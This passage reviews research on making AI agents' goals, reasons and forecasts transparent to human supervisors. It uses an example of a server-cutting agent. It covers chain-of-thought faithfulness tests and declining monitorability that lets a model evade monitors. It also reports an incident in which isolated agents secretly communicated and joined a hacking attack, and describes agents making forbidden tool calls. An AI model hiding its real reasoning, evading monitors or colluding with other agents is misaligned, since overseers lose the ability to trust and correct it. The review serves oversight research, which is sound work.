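Expertise alone explains the results poorly. Professionals benefited from transparency in the navigator study and in two of the nuclear experiments, but not in the third. Rajabiyazdi's pooled studies can't settle how much expertise matters, because she classed only one of the ten as demanding a high level of skill.

Experience could increase or reduce the benefit of transparency. A navigator who knows the collision rules can recognise a bad reason from the system faster than a student, but may need the reason less because the right manoeuvre is already obvious. Researchers could distinguish these effects by giving novices and professionals the same displays and including some wrong system decisions that only an expert would notice.

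Differences in what the displays contained probably explain more. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had used the SAT levels inconsistently, sometimes within one display. They also point out that researchers would learn more by including a baseline control. Without one, an experiment such as the second IMPACT test measures only the benefit of adding information to an already fairly transparent display. The effect could be small even if the information that all participants already had was of large benefit.

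The agent's reliability also affects what an experiment can detect. If the agent is always right, people can improve their accuracy only by agreeing with it more often, so a display that merely makes the agent more persuasive will appear to work. If the agent is often wrong, as in IMPACT, a display can also improve accuracy by helping people reject bad advice. A review that averages results across both kinds of agent therefore combines the effects of persuasion and error detection.

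Some apparent benefits of transparency may come from ordinary improvements to the display. A fuller display may have a clearer layout or include facts about the task that would help even if there were no agent. Suppose a collision-avoidance system explains a turn by showing that another ship will pass within 200 metres. The navigator learns both why the system is turning and something about the traffic, and either could explain an improvement in awareness.

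A fair comparison would give a control group the same distance, in the same place on the screen, without presenting it as the agent's reason. The Australian experiment that showed people the Recommender's calculations without its recommendation is a rare step toward this. Without such controls, a positive result can still justify using the tested display, but it doesn't establish that seeing the agent's reasoning caused the improvement.

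As in the squad-robot experiments, awareness scores may also have been higher partly because the display showed people the answers. The finding that navigators understood more would be more convincing alongside a count of the bad manoeuvres they prevented.

These difficulties support Jamieson and Skraaning's view, in a reply to Kaber, that designers should rely on prototypes and experiments in complex work environments. They write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models have been of little use for predicting performance. This is a strong claim from researchers who mostly study complex process control, but the third nuclear experiment illustrates it well.

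### Does workload really stay the same?

Researchers often say that transparency helps operators without increasing their workload. Their evidence is usually that workload ratings did not differ significantly, which means only that the experiment did not detect a difference.

Suppose that 24 people rate their workload out of 100 with each of two displays, and the fuller display scores 2 points higher on average. If the changes in people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +7. The researchers would correctly report no significant difference, although the results are compatible with a 7-point rise. Comparisons between separate groups are usually even less precise. With 20 people in each group and a standard deviation of 18 points, the interval extends about 12 points on either side of the observed difference.

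Researchers who want to show that workload stays the same can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a rise would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. In the first example, if a 5-point change mattered and the observed difference was still 2, they would need about 46 people instead of 24.

Reviewers who merely count null results can miss a real effect. Suppose a fuller display raises workload by 0.3 standard deviations, and five teams each compare it with a sparser display, using 24 people who try both. Each team has about a 29 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. Slightly more than half the time, at least four of the five would miss it, and a reviewer who counted their results would probably conclude that transparency does not raise workload. Pooling the measured differences would be much more informative, but Rajabiyazdi had not yet done this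 for workload.

Workload ratings can also miss effort that people spread over a longer time. The navigators took longer to understand the system when they saw its reasoning, but they did not report a higher workload, perhaps because they read the extra information at a comfortable pace. Under a tight deadline, they might have felt the strain or skipped some of the reasoning.

Other measures do not consistently show a hidden increase in workload. The Army aviators' pupils widened from their resting size by about 6 per cent with the panel and 9 per cent without it, but the difference was not significant. The evidence that transparency generally raises workload is therefore also weak. A large increase seems unlikely in the tasks studied, but researchers could easily have missed a modest one.

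A modest increase in missed threats might be worth accepting if operators caught more bad plans. Experiments that also count missed threats, as some of the squad-robot studies did, could measure this trade-off if researchers set a limit on extra misses beforehand.

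## Applying the three levels to language-model software agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, calls software tools to carry it out and reads the results before choosing its next step. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes coding agents as repeating this loop until they submit their work or something stops them.

Chen and colleagues wrote the SAT model for robots and vehicles, but an operator can ask a software agent the same three questions. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, extend the three levels to agents in general, including virtual assistants. Like Sanneman and Shah, they put the agent's goals at Level 2. They propose a design but did not test it in an experiment, so the case for using the levels on software depends largely on how well the older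 findings apply there.

### An agent that cuts the server bill

Suppose an online shop rents 40 servers from a cloud provider at 50 cents an hour each, and an agent must cut the bill by a quarter. It plans to move all the work onto 30 servers and shut down the other 10.

| Level | On the display | What the operator can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Goal: cut the bill by a quarter. Step 3 of 5: copying the checkout service to other servers. All 40 servers still running. | Whether the agent is doing the right job, and whether there is still time to stop it |
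| **2** | Evidence: the busiest hour of the past 14 days used 55 per cent of capacity. Constraint: keep the remaining servers below 85 per cent. | Whether the evidence covers what is coming |
| **3** | Saves $3,650 a month. The same busy hour would use 73 per cent of the remaining capacity. Overload if traffic rises more than 36 per cent above it. Servers restart in ten minutes, but files on their own disks are lost for good. | Whether the saving is worth the risk |

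The busiest hour needed 22 servers' worth of work (55 per cent of 40), which is 73 per cent of 30. But the operator knows that the shop is holding a sale on Friday, and that last year's sale raised traffic by half. The same increase would require 33 servers, more than the 30 available, so the shop would go down during the sale. The operator can see from the words "past 14 days" that the agent's evidence leaves out the last sale. The agent can avoid the problem by waiting until Monday.

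Whether a change can be undone belongs at Level 3, because it concerns what happens afterwards. This matters a great deal for software agents, which often act first and have the operator review the work later. The display should also show which parts of a change can be undone. If an agent shuts down a server and deletes files, for example, the operator can easily restart the server but can't recover the files. A sensible design would therefore let the agent shut down servers by itself but make it ask before deleting anything. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in the research review *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, similarly want reversibility to help determine when an agent acts, asks or hands back control. They warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that referring a decision to someone doesn't help if that person lacks the context,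 time or expertise to make it.

The harbour drone's planner calculates its battery forecast, but a language model can write "saves $3,650 a month" without calculating anything. The display should therefore take the saving from the provider's price list and the load from monitoring records. A separate problem is that the reasons the model gives for its choice may not match what actually caused it.

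### How the work differs from supervising vehicles

| Feature | Experiments with vehicles and decision aids | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | Two plans, or one plan to accept or reject | Any change that the agent or operator can think of |
| **Display** | The same items in the same places | Text that varies in length, order and content |
| **Right answer** | Set by the researchers | Often disputed, and may change during the task |
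| **Time** | Usually seconds, up to about a minute | Minutes to hours, often with the operator away |
| **Number of agents** | Usually one, even when it directs several vehicles | One to more than a thousand |

The open-ended choice makes it harder to benefit from catching an error. An IMPACT participant who rejected Plan A had Plan B on the screen, while an operator who rejects the server plan has to decide whether to delay it, shut down fewer servers or cut costs elsewhere.

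Free text makes omissions harder to see. Someone who uses the Recommender's display can learn where a storm symbol should appear and notice when it is missing. A written report has no set place for each item, so if the server agent never considered the sale, its report will still read well without it. A fixed form with a line for "Events in the next 30 days" would make the omission visible as a blank.

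Disputed answers are a problem for researchers as well as operators. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Participants also changed their goals once they saw partial results. Researchers can't calculate a hit rate until they decide which answers are correct, so they tend to choose tasks with one answer and leave out much of the real work.

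An operator who has hours instead of seconds should find it easier to read explanations, but may return to find that the agent has made dozens of decisions. *Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who use agents for long projects. One found by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another saw an agent discard promising hypotheses without giving a reason. The interviewees delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question.

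### The closest experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared SAT Levels 1, 2 and 3 on a language-model agent. The closest is the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which 12 employees of a technology company judged whether a web agent had answered questions correctly. They reviewed four finished tasks with each of two displays, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

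The standard display listed the agent's actions and explanations beside screenshots. The other display added a checklist of what the task required, a list of the assumptions the agent had made, and links from each item to the evidence. Most of these additions were Level 2 information in the SAT model, and the standard display already provided Level 1 and some Level 2 information. There was little to project at Level 3 because the agent had finished.

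| | Standard display | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers accepted, out of 24** | 22 | 24 |
| **Wrong answers rejected, out of 24** | 13 | 13 |
| **Average time to reject a wrong answer** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7** | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers report overall accuracy of 73 and 77 per cent. The counts in the first two rows follow from those figures and the average confidence ratings. As in the Australian experiments, participants accepted more correct answers but caught no more wrong ones. The difference is only two judgements and could easily be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from almost nothing to very large.

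The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks caused some of that confidence. They filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent claimed to have met it, even when it hadn't. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

*Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) reports a far larger benefit from showing reasons. Human experts worked with groups of language-model agents in a simulated emergency. When the system hid its reasoning, casualties averaged 119.5 instead of 31.5, workload rose from 25 to 71, and trust fell from 8.7 to 2.1 out of 10. The experts reportedly ignored the agents' suggestions or redid the work themselves. However, the comparison removed a whole communication protocol, which, according to the paper, gives people agency as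 well as transparency. The result fits the idea that experts underuse an agent they cannot check, but it is weak evidence that showing reasons alone produces the benefit.

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built and used systems made of several language-model agents. Some wanted developers to see everything, including what each agent knew when it made a decision, but wanted users to get a summary and a clear statement of what the system cannot do. One said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something has gone wrong.

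Most of their requests concerned actions and reasons, and they said little about forecasts, which is natural for people who mainly need to find faults. But a server agent built to meet these requests might never warn anyone about an overload. It would keep an excellent record of why it shut down ten servers, but people might only read it after the shop had crashed.

### Which lessons carry over

Checkable information probably helps people who supervise software agents too, because its value doesn't depend on anything specific to vehicles. A participant in the convoy experiment could compare "dense fog" with a message that the fog had cleared, and the server operator can compare "past 14 days" with the date of the last sale.

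The second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives some direct support. Twelve people judged an agent's answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 65 per cent of the wrong answers when given a list of requirements and assumptions, but only 39 per cent when given a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Each format came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in task difficulty.

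In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) report a similar result. They showed 50 people a language model's reasoning in six formats and planted errors in some of it. People picked out the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time with plain step-by-step text, but 57.1 per cent of the time with a plan followed by its execution. They also saw more errors that weren't there in the plan format, yet slightly more people preferred it. The model was answering questions rather than acting as an agent, and each percentage comes from at most a few dozen judgements.

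Both studies suggest that an outline of the process does little to help supervisors find mistakes. "Measure the load, choose servers, move the work, shut down the rest" is a good plan, but it would look just as good if the agent had used the wrong 14 days of data. The inference that specific, checkable facts help is therefore moderately strong, though the size of the benefit is not yet known.

There is good reason to expect that people can agree with an agent more often without catching more of its errors. The Australian experiments found this repeatedly, and the small web-agent study suggests the same. Fluent text may make the problem worse because, as Mirsky and colleagues note, a fluent rationale can increase acceptance without faithfully identifying the basis for a recommendation. This inference is fairly strong as a warning to designers but much weaker as a prediction about any particular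 display, since the convoy participants did catch more errors when a reason named the outdated fact.

People also miss errors when the display only reports success. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants still fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

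This experiment varied whether a failure was visible but not what the agent explained, so it cannot show whether giving reasons would have helped. It does show that a true statement at Level 1 ("checks passed") can leave people confident in bad work. Knowing the subject seemed to help, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden mistakes, and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. People with more experience of using agents did no better than those with less.

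The evidence that ambiguous detail can cancel a benefit is the hardest to apply to language-model agents. It comes mainly from one convoy experiment, where the age of RoboLeader's information probably confused people but may have misled them for another reason. Language-model agents also produce ambiguous signals, such as a green tick that could mean either that the agent believes it met a requirement or that a separate program confirmed it. But no experiment has shown that clarifying the tick's meaning would help people catch more errors.

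Research on long explanations is relevant but doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity. According to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues found that wordy reasoning can impair people's performance and leave them poor judges of how well they did. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated one model's raw reasoning as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of the formats tested. Summaries were easier to follow, but a summary may leave out the mistake.

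People often skip optional detail with these agents too, and here the evidence about behaviour is fairly direct. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped an agent's reasoning or gave up on it because it was too long or took too much attention. In the web-agent study with three summaries, only half the participants used the full record, although it was always on the screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a few people who missed details in a reduced view, and others who watched the agent's conversation instead of the website it was using.

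*From Review to Reuse* (2026) identifies an overview with individual steps underneath as a recurring principle in this field. This is a reasonable way to organise a long record, but the operator needs a reason to open the right step. The server display should therefore show the 14-day window and the permanent deletion in the overview, with the list of commands underneath.

Many users prefer occasional prompts to a constant stream of detail. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, *Hedwig* (2026) found that 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. But 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and a reassuring summary at a milestone would not prevent those bugs.

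A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that immediately followed a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Overall, participants caught about as many hidden mistakes before seeing an obvious failure as after it.

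### Language models that direct robots

A language model is an obvious candidate for interpreting the operator's orders in the Pentagon's drone contest. The operator would then have to interpret free text while a craft is due to arrive in six minutes.

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions and the robot asks for help when the model is too uncertain. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to set the threshold for asking. This gives the designer a guarantee about how often the robot will complete its task, while limiting unnecessary questions.

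KnowNo asks the operator a question when it is uncertain, whereas a confidence label leaves the operator to decide what to do about a doubtful plan. This would help when a harbour operator says "follow that boat" and there are two boats on the screen. But the guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the past cases and the human answers correctly. It also does not cover whether the operator would catch a bad plan that the language model rated with high confidence and explained well.

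A conventional planner should calculate the route, arrival time and battery charge shown on the display. Like the server agent's figures, these numbers should not come from the language model.

### When there are too many agents to watch

Even one agent can produce more than its operator can check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a programmer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they began using agents. Reading 20,000 lines at 500 lines an hour would take 40 hours.

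The problem is much larger with hundreds of agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An operator would need three hours and twenty minutes to look at all 1,200 agents for ten seconds each, and about 97 hours to read the messages and files at five seconds each.

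More operators would reduce the reading time, but a separate display for each agent would still miss many of the important interactions between agents. Suppose the shop has one agent for its checkout, another for its search page, and ten spare servers for emergencies. Each agent's display reads "In case of overload, use eight spare servers". Each forecast is correct by itself, but if the checkout and search page overload at the same time, the agents will need 16 servers and have only ten. To see this conflict, an operator would need a display organised by resource, such as "Spare servers: 10 available, 16 promised".

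A display for each agent may also leave out an unauthorized communication channel, because designers usually show only the channels they know about. Network traffic records that the agents cannot alter could show that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were writing to the same place. Because this pattern spans many agents, it would not appear in any single agent's goal, reason or forecast.

One of the builders interviewed by Naik and colleagues suggested showing the agents' conversation as a scrollable group chat, and others wanted step-by-step logs. A chat would work for five agents, but one with 70,000 messages would mostly be useful for an investigation afterwards, once somebody knew what to search for.

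Swarm displays offer limited help because an average across 1,200 agents doing different jobs is not useful. A summary such as "98 per cent on schedule" could also hide the few agents that most need attention.

Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the software coordinating a group of agents should record what each agent is doing, who is responsible for what, and which commitments are outstanding. They also want people to be able to limit an agent's tools, resources and scope without specifying every action. For the shop, the cloud provider's permission system could block any agent from using a spare server that another agent has reserved, or from deleting files without approval. The operator would then see a short list of blocked actions and conflicting reservations, and could view the information at all three levels for the agents involved.

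## Whether an agent's stated reasoning is its actual reasoning

Level 2 of the SAT model assumes that the reasons on the display are the ones that produced the plan. In the laboratory experiments, researchers made sure of this by scripting both the agent and its display. For example, when a storm was missing from the Recommender's display, it was also missing from the Recommender's calculation.

A language model's written explanation may omit or misstate what made the model choose one plan over another. Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined papers that use chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Of the 27 on autonomous systems, 17 presented this text as a way to interpret the model.

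### Plausible, faithful and useful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person reading it, and faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the choice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) applied this distinction to language models and warned that demand for user-friendly explanations could make them less faithful. An operator also needs to know whether an explanation helps catch errors.

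Suppose the server agent has to pick ten of the online shop's 40 servers to shut down. A settings file uses the code "pool 7" to mark ten servers as spare, so the agent picks those. But the file is out of date, and one of the ten now holds the shop's backups. The agent could explain its choice in several ways.

| Explanation | Plausible? | Faithful? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"These are the ten least busy servers."** | Yes, and it happens to be true | No, the agent did not consider how busy they were | No, the operator has no reason to look further |
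| **"Selected: pool 7."** | No, the operator does not know the code | Yes | No, the operator cannot tell what to check |
| **"These servers have never stored a file."** | No, every server stores files | No | Yes, the operator looks at the files and finds the backups |

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is right if the operator plans to correct the stated reason and expects the agent's choice to change. But the paper also recommends treating explanations as arguments to evaluate, and an operator who does that can benefit from checking a claim even if it had no influence on the agent's plan.

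The first explanation is the most dangerous because it gives the operator a convincing reason to approve a bad choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

### Hints in the questions

Researchers cannot simply look up a model's real reasons, so they plant one and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Studies from 2023 had already shown that models could follow a biased prompt without mentioning the bias. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. The test works as follows:

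1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a professor's opinion or a data tag containing an answer key.
3. If it switches to that option, the researchers infer that the hint influenced it.
4. They then check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of completeness.

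Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of the cases where it had influenced them, and rates for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. The rate was lowest, at 36 per cent, when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before, and highest, at 79 per cent, when the hint came from unauthorised access to an answer key. A model's size had little to do with its rate.

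These percentages depend heavily on the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same responses by a second method raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68 to 99 per cent.

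A model with a high disclosure rate can also leave many influences undisclosed if it follows hints often. Qwen3.5-27B followed about 45 per cent of hints and disclosed the hint in 68 per cent of those cases. Seed-1.6-Flash followed 22 per cent and disclosed the hint in 40 per cent of those cases. Both models therefore followed a hint without disclosing it on about 14 of every 100 hinted questions.

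An operator may also learn more if the display shows a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in cases where a model had followed a hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55 per cent of these cases, in both texts in 32 per cent, and in neither in 12 per cent. An operator who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

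The exact size of this gap is uncertain because Young searched for keywords such as "expert" and "consistent". Long reasoning can contain these words for other reasons, while a short answer has little room to mention anything. But some models' answers almost never mentioned the hint, so keyword matching is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions without planted hints, although models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful.

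Agents must also turn their reasoning into a decision and then an action. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be justifications after the fact. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out their stated decisions but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. For example, the server agent might correctly calculate that Friday's sale needs 33 servers, then decide to keep only 30. In the same study, the measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold with the method used to extract the stated decision from the text.

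### When a task needs written reasoning

A model can follow a professor's opinion without working anything out, so it does not need to write about that opinion. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether written reasoning reveals more when the model needs it. The researchers gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, some of which took several steps to decipher. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly left out both its main steps and any mention of the clue.

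This standard is looser than Anthropic's. A model could pass by writing out the steps needed to decipher the clue, even if it gave a false source for the numbers. When METR required models to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues. The looser standard is enough for an operator who wants to check a calculation, but not for one who needs to know where a number came from.

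METR also had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that did not. The detector would still raise many false alarms if clue use were rare. If 100 out of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be correct. METR also used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, so the detector might do worse in ordinary use.

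Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. Simple hints made models 3 to 38 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint. Hints that required a calculation increased this likelihood by at most 5 points. Dhoot cautions that some models may have been unable to work out the harder hints, so the smaller increase does not show that models were more inclined to disclose them.

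Other research also suggests that written reasoning is informative:

- OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. In almost every setting tested, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.
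- Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

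Written reasoning is therefore probably better at revealing a bad calculation than a bad starting point. The server agent needs several steps to work out how much load the remaining 30 servers can carry, so a mistake would likely appear in its reasoning. Following the "pool 7" code takes no calculation, and the agent could do it without mentioning the code.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company called the decrease "substantial" and found it across most lengths of output. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought, and in adversarial tests it could sometimes evade OpenAI's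 monitors.

OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. But in a later revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

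In December 2025, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for reasoning models, did not appear to reduce monitorability much at the scale then in use. The decline nine months later means that designers cannot assume a new model's reasoning will be as informative as the last one's, so they should retest any display that relies on it when the model changes. Changes in architecture could also make future models' reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared Astra's reported architecture would set a precedent, eventually leading to models whose reasoning people cannot read at all.

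### Can agents predict their own success?

Similarly, at Level 3, an agent's stated confidence may not match its chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

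| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column shows how often the reviewer would give a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the estimates would barely help an operator decide which work to check.

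This is harder to fix than overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues could make GPT's estimates closely match its success rate by rescaling them, but rescaling does not change which pieces of work get the highest estimates. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs also reduced overconfidence, but it lowered GPT's estimates for successes and failures by about the same amount. It lowered the other two models' estimates more for failures than for successes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

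Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, but again the differences could be due to chance. During the work, confidence fell on 71 per cent of GPT's tasks and 97 per cent of Claude's, with little difference between successful and failed tasks.

These models are no longer the newest, and training may help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent on the actual outcomes of its attempts can make its confidence a reliable early signal of whether it will reach its goal. This method needs a clear measure of success, which may be hard to define for much of an operator's work.

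Predicting success is also different from predicting the effects of an action. The server agent could correctly predict that it will cut the bill by a quarter but fail to predict that the shop will lose its backups. Kaddour and colleagues tested only how well agents predicted whether the programming work would succeed, so their results do not show how well agents foresee side effects.

### What to check independently

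An operator can check what an agent did without first determining whether its explanation is faithful. Other systems can supply much of the evidence, as long as the agent cannot alter their records.

| Check | Independent source | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded actions** | The cloud provider's log | The agent reported copying the backups, but the log shows no copy |
| **Inputs** | Saved copies of the files and data the agent read | The settings file was two years old |
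| **System state** | A separate monitoring program | The checkout service is running on 28 servers, not 30 |
| **Outcome** | The agent's projection, saved before it acted | Projected load was 73 per cent, but actual load reached 81 |

Recorded actions matter because an agent that reasons well can still behave badly. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a way to detect when an agent identifies a risk in its reasoning but still makes a forbidden tool call. An operator who read only the reasoning might conclude that the agent had avoided the danger.

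Input records show what the agent could have used, but not what influenced it. The operator can test whether the "pool 7" code did by running the agent on a copy of the system with the code removed. One changed plan would prove little because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a language model's output can vary even when the input is the same, and trivial changes in wording can also affect it. But if the agent picked the same ten servers in nine of ten runs with the code and only one of ten without it, the code would be the likely reason.

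The operator also needs to compare the agent's predictions with more than one outcome, since a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success will sometimes fail. Suppose the agent gives that figure for 20 separate changes and only 12 succeed. If the figure were accurate and the changes independent, 12 or fewer would succeed in less than one in 1,000 such sets, so the operator should stop relying on the figure. The record of outcomes includes only the plans that the operator approved, so if the operator rejects many of the bad ones, the agent will look more reliable than it is.

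A comparison with the outcome comes too late when an action cannot be undone. The operator should therefore get a list of what each of the ten servers stores, directly from the servers, before approving the shutdown. The list would show the backups whatever reason the agent gave for its choice.
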